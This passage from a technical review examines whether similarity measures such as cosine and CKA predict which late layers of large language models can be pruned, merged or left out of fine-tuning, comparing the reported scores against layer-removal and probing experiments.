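| Top-component removal | The directions of largest variance | The next-largest directions | Depends on the number removed; may delete different content from each layer | Do the layers match apart from their dominant patterns? |
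| Whitening | All differences in variance between directions | Chance overlap, which it increases | Magnifies noise; ignores changes of scale; needs many tokens | How much do the layers share, up to a linear map? |
| Debiased CKA | Average chance similarity | Dominant directions; groups of related tokens | A small bias from dividing estimates | Are the layers more similar than shuffled ones are on average? |
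| Permutation baseline | Chance similarity, for any score | Dominant directions; groups of related tokens, unless shuffling preserves them | The threshold may follow the wrong pair of layers | Is the score higher than shuffling would produce? |
| Ranking coordinates | The size of outliers within a vector | Offsets spread over many coordinates | Magnifies small coordinates; depends on the coordinate system | Do two hidden states order their coordinates alike? |
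| RSA with ranks | The size of gaps between dissimilarities | Large directions that decide the order of pairs | Ignores changes that preserve the order | Do the layers order pairs of tokens alike? |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours | All distances, apart from which tokens are closest | Offsets and large directions that decide the neighbours | Depends on k; ignores the global arrangement | Do tokens have the same closest neighbours? |

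## Late-layer similarity claims checked against model behaviour

Researchers have used high similarity scores, usually uncorrected, to justify deleting late layers, merging them or leaving them out of fine-tuning. Experiments that remove or retrain layers show how well these scores predict what the layers do.

### Pruning by raw cosine

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) took the raw cosine between each layer's input and output, averaged it over all tokens of a text sample, and deleted the layers with the highest values. Removing about 27% of Llama-2-7B this way lowered its score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, only from 45.4 to 44.0. But its score fell from 71.3 to 53.0 on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense reasoning, and from 19.4 to 0.7 on XSum, which tests summarization.

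The last layer was an exception to the apparent redundancy. Deleting it raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only its attention part raised perplexity to 7.65, so the feed-forward part accounts for almost all the increase.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between the hidden states at the start and end of each block of layers, using only the last token of each text. They deleted the block with the smallest angle, then "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning. The Llama-2 models kept their MMLU accuracy until about half of their layers were removed, Mistral-7B until about 35% and the Qwen models until about 20%. Beyond those points, accuracy dropped to chance. In Llama-2-70B, however, any amount of pruning lowered accuracy on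 HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

After healing, deleting the deepest layers but keeping the last one worked almost as well as using angles to choose which block to delete. Without healing, this simpler rule did much worse. The raw angles therefore helped identify which block to delete, but the results after healing are weak evidence of that.

Excluding the first token would hardly change either study. Gromov and colleagues used only last tokens, and Men and colleagues weighted every token equally in their averages. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one token with a cosine of 1 raises an average of 0.95 to only 0.95005. Centering or standardization could matter more, because a shared offset or an outlier dimension can affect every token. Even then, the correction would change which layers are pruned only if it changed the order of the layers or blocks.

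The choice of measure can also change how layers rank by similarity. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) reports that dot products make deeper layers look more similar, while Euclidean distances do the same for earlier layers.

### Layers called idle

Shao and colleagues apply their 95% threshold for idle layers to the raw cosine at the last token of each question. They measured this cosine in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on three logic datasets and GSM8K.

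A layer whose input and output have a cosine of 0.95 can still make a substantial update. If the update is at right angles to the residual stream, it is about a third as long as the stream. If six consecutive layers each add such an update in a new direction, the cosine between the first input and the last output falls to 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. Every layer could therefore count as idle even if the group changes the hidden state considerably. Gromov and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the start and end of a whole block.

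Shao and colleagues use their division into stages to choose which layers to fine-tune, based on how sensitive the model is to quantization (storing weights at lower precision) in each stage. Because the quantization test already measures behaviour, better fine-tuning results would not show that the layers above 95% are idle.

### Blocks of similar late layers under CKA

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, studied RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, three relatives of BERT, after fine-tuning them on twelve language tasks. They computed CKA on the classifier token, whose final hidden state the model uses to choose its answer. In almost every RoBERTa and ALBERT model, the early layers formed one block of similar layers and the late layers formed another. ELECTRA rarely showed this pattern.

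Phang and colleagues tested whether the late layers mattered by passing the classifier token's state from an earlier layer directly to the output stage. With no further training, RoBERTa classified Yelp reviews almost as well without its top four layers (95.5 versus 96.1). ELECTRA did extremely badly when almost any number of layers was removed. Uncorrected CKA therefore distinguished the models that could do without their late layers from ELECTRA, which could not.

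Removing the top component might have hidden this result. On a task with two possible answers, the top component of the late classifier states may separate one answer from the other. Removing it would then delete the pattern that the output depends on.

The CKA blocks that Ding, Zhu and colleagues found in LLaMA and Vicuna models lie mainly in the middle layers. Their merging method worked reasonably well. With 20% of LLaMA3-8B pruned, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 67.0, compared with 63.3 and 57.5 for the two competing methods that remove whole layers. These results don't directly validate the CKA blocks, because CKA only suggested which range of layers to merge. For each merge, the researchers checked whether the merged model's final hidden states still resembled the original's.

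| Claim | Measure | Tokens | Preprocessing | Corrections that could change the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues: prunable layers | Cross-layer cosine | All tokens | None | Centering, standardization |
| Gromov and colleagues: prunable blocks | Angle between hidden states | Last token | None | Centering, standardization |
| Shao and colleagues: idle layers | Cross-layer cosine | Last token | None | Centering, standardization |
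| Phang and colleagues: late blocks | CKA | Classifier token | Centering only | Top-component removal, debiasing on small datasets |
| Ding, Zhu and colleagues: middle blocks | Linear CKA | Text samples | Centering only | Excluding extreme tokens, top-component removal |

### Removing one layer at a time

Hinostroza and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether cosine similarity indicates a layer's importance. They removed single layers from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo and measured the effect on accuracy across ten datasets. Their relevance score is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses when a layer is removed. If accuracy falls from 75% to 50% on questions where guessing gives 25%, the score is 0.5.

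For each model and dataset, Hinostroza and colleagues ranked 28 layers by cosine and by relevance, leaving out the first two and last two layers because these are clearly important. A layer's two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases, which is barely better than the 96.4% (27 of 28) expected from a random ranking. However, this criterion counts even a difference of one place, which is strict when several layers have nearly the same effect. Counting only errors that they consider substantial, cosine was wrong in 53.6% of cases.

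The correlation between a layer's cosine-based score and the change in accuracy after its removal was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A perfect predictor would give −1. These figures combine all ten datasets, which makes a strong correlation difficult to reach because a layer's cosine hardly changes between datasets, while the effect of removing it can change a lot. For example, removing OLMo's layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on maths problems and by about 1% on a coding dataset.

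Cosine similarity was most misleading for OLMo's layer 16, which looked unimportant by that measure, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average. That layer is in the middle of the model, so the result doesn't show that late layers with high cosines are important. Removing Mistral's layer 23, near the start of the last third of the model, raised accuracy by about 25% on the maths dataset and lowered it by about 6% on the coding dataset.

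Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that cosine can fail completely. For any dataset without repeated inputs, one can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy in which the layer that changes its input least is indispensable. Its score of one minus cosine can be as small as one likes, yet accuracy falls to zero without it. The construction needs two ingredients:

- **A snowball effect.** The layer makes a tiny change, which later layers amplify until it determines the answer.
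- **Irrelevant dimensions.** The other layers make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer, so they look more important than they are.

The proof shows what is possible, not how often it happens. OLMo's layer 16 suggests that something similar occurs in trained models.

A poor choice of which layers to remove can also make a task look more dependent on depth than it is. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated Gromov and colleagues' pruning experiment on LLaMA-3-8B, but ranked layers by how much removing them lowered accuracy on the task's training data. On HellaSwag, the model then kept more than 75% accuracy after losing 22% of its layers, and its accuracy fell less than with the cosine ranking.

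Tests that remove one layer at a time don't show what happens when several are removed together, and their results depend on the test data. *Streamlining Redundant Layers* rejects perplexity as a criterion because the layers it selects for removal vary with the text used. Hinostroza and colleagues also found that their method was sensitive to the choice of dataset when they pruned a model for general use.

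### Where raw cosine is useful

Cosine can help identify which layers to train. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They added these matrices only to layers whose raw input-output cosine, measured at the last token of each prompt, was below a threshold.

| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on maths | Maths average | Commonsense average |
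|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| All layers adapted | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| Only low-cosine layers adapted | 66.9 | 58.1 |

The selective method learned the maths task slightly better and preserved most of the commonsense performance that ordinary LoRA lost. Some of that benefit may come simply from changing fewer layers.

Pang and colleagues explain the result with the empirical Fisher score, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct response with respect to a layer's parameters. A high score means small changes to those parameters have a large effect on the task. Across four models and two tasks, the rank correlation between this score and cosine was between −0.76 and −0.91.

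However, the Fisher score and cosine both vary systematically with depth. The Fisher score is generally high in early layers, falls in later ones and rises again at the end, while cosine does roughly the opposite. These trends alone could produce a strong correlation even if cosine were useless for choosing between neighbouring layers. Pang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the Fisher score from cosine, but the bound assumes that the task is sensitive to the layer's update on average. Hinostroza and colleagues' construction relies on cases where this sensitivity varies greatly between layers.

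Using cosine to decide which layers to train is also less risky than using it to decide which to delete, because a layer left out of training still performs its original computation. A layer may be essential to a new task without needing any adjustment for it.

Some late-layer redundancy can be detected without comparing hidden states. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of removing attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention component. Heads that direct much of their attention to the marker at the start of the text are concentrated in deeper layers, and removing them consistently leaves accuracy nearly unchanged. Removing other heads has more variable effects and sometimes lowers accuracy. So parts of late layers can be removed with little loss of accuracy, even if cosine is unreliable for judging whole layers.

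### Similarity measures against probes and predictions

Other studies test whether similarity measures detect differences that affect behaviour. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they measured how well a linear probe could still identify a sentence's sentiment. They counted a similarity measure as detecting the change once its distance between the altered and original layers exceeded its typical distance between BERT models trained from different random starting points.

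CKA passed this threshold only after 97% of the components were deleted. By then, probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). A few dominant components can keep CKA near 1 even when smaller components that probe accuracy depends on are removed.

Projection-weighted canonical correlation (PWCCA), which gives more weight to canonical directions that account for more of a layer's activity, detected the change after 55% of the components were deleted and accuracy had fallen to 75%. But it was very sensitive to random initialization. By this measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after the best possible rotation, fell between the two, detecting the change at 85% deletion, when accuracy was 70%.

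Ding, Denain and Steinhardt then measured the rank correlation between each distance and differences in accuracy across many versions of BERT.

| What varies | Accuracy compared | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Training seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading inference problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
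| Both seeds | Problems with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Problems with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when the layers came from different depths, which is the most relevant comparison here. But that test covers all 12 layers, so it doesn't show that CKA can distinguish between neighbouring late layers. The third row also makes PWCCA's sensitivity to random seeds look less like a defect, because some seeds do lead to different behaviour on unfamiliar problems.

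*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 similarity measures on a larger set of tests. Its language models were BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned on two classification datasets. CKA had the best median rank for language models, followed by distance correlation, which compares tables of pairwise distances. But CKA ranked eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models.

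CKA was not the best on every language test either. These are the results for BERT on sentiment classification, using the classifier token:

| Test | CKA | RSA | Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Tracks differences in predictions | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| Separates models trained on true and random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
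| Separates models that rely on different shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Separates models trained with different augmentation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Similarity falls as layers get further apart | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations, and the other rows measure how well the scores separate groups of models. PWCCA gets a perfect score on the layer test but does worst of the four measures on every other test. So putting layers in the right order is not evidence that a measure reflects behaviour.

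The other five tests compare the last layers of different models, so they provide little evidence about late layers within one model. Klabunde and colleagues also didn't test different preprocessing for each measure, but they included two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they scale each layer to the same overall size. Scaling lowered the result on the random-label test from 0.86 to 0.49, so even a simple preprocessing step can change how well a measure tracks a difference between models.

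### Several corrections on recent models

There doesn't seem to be a published study that applies several corrections to the late layers of one recent language model. The closest is by Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. They averaged the hidden states within each of 10,000 web passages and computed CKA between all pairs of layers in sixteen models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and five Qwen3.5 models. For a model with L layers, they combine the scores into an effective depth:

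effective depth = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

Here ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers k apart. Since there are L − k such pairs, the formula simplifies to 1 divided by the average of the L by L table of CKA scores.

Gahtan and colleagues used a reference model in which every layer adds an update with the same covariance, uncorrelated with the other layers' updates. In that model, the CKA between an earlier layer l and a later layer m is l/m, and the average over the CKA table is slightly above 0.5. Fifteen of the sixteen models tested had a higher average. After further comparisons, the researchers attributed most of the excess to correlations between the layers' updates.

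This similarity remained after the corrections. All sixteen models were above the reference when Gahtan and colleagues removed the top component, and also when they instead scaled every token to length 1 before averaging. Using an unbiased estimator made almost no difference, as expected with 10,000 samples.

In some models the controls raised similarity. Llama-3.1-8B puts a start marker before each text, and this marker has an extremely large norm in an early layer. When Gahtan and colleagues used only the token after the marker, the average CKA rose from about 0.68 to 0.87. In Gemma-3-12B, the one model below the reference, the average rose from 0.43 to between 0.70 and 0.88, depending on the control. This fits the prediction that a token can lower CKA between layers where its norm is extreme and layers where it isn't. But using a single token also removes the averaging over the rest of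 the passage, so excluding the marker may not account for the whole increase.

These averages cover the full depth of each model. Pairs of layers within the last third make up only about a ninth of the table, so the late-layer scores could change considerably without much effect on the average. The masking experiment with Qwen3 doesn't fill this gap either, because it compared two models and tested one correction. Several comparisons are still missing:

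- scores for the same late layers and tokens after centering, standardization, top-component removal and whitening, each with its own chance level
- a test of whether any corrected score predicts the accuracy lost after removing a layer better than raw cosine does
- CKA maps of late layers with and without extreme tokens, followed by removal of the layers that still look alike

### Why similarity and removability differ

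Whether layers can be removed without much harm depends on the task and on any training after the removal. Gromov and colleagues deleted layers from Llama-2-70B with little effect on MMLU but a clear loss on GSM8K. Healing, which is fine-tuning after the deletion, repaired much of the damage without changing how similar the layers had been in the original model.

Layers can be very similar even if each one contributes something unique. In the reference model of Gahtan and colleagues, layers 30 and 31 have a CKA of 30/31, or about 0.97, yet layer 31 adds as much as any other layer and supplies information that no other layer does. Whether the model can do without layer 31 depends on whether the output uses that information.

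If a layer only rotates the hidden states, its output has a CKA of 1 with its input, yet removing the layer leaves the next one with inputs in the wrong coordinates. A layer that writes large values into coordinates that later layers ignore has a low similarity score but can be removed without harm.

No correction can close the gap between similarity scores and model behaviour, because all of them use only the hidden states at the layers being compared. Suppose a layer writes +0.01 or −0.01 into a previously empty coordinate of a hidden state with length 1, and a later layer uses the sign to choose between two answers. The cross-layer cosine is 0.99995. Standardization gives the new coordinate as much weight as any other, but with 4,096 coordinates the cosine still only falls to about 0.9999. Full whitening gives about the same value for CKA. Yet removing the layer would reduce the model's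 accuracy on that choice to chance. In a copy of the model whose later layers don't use that coordinate, all these scores would be the same, but removing the layer would not change the output.
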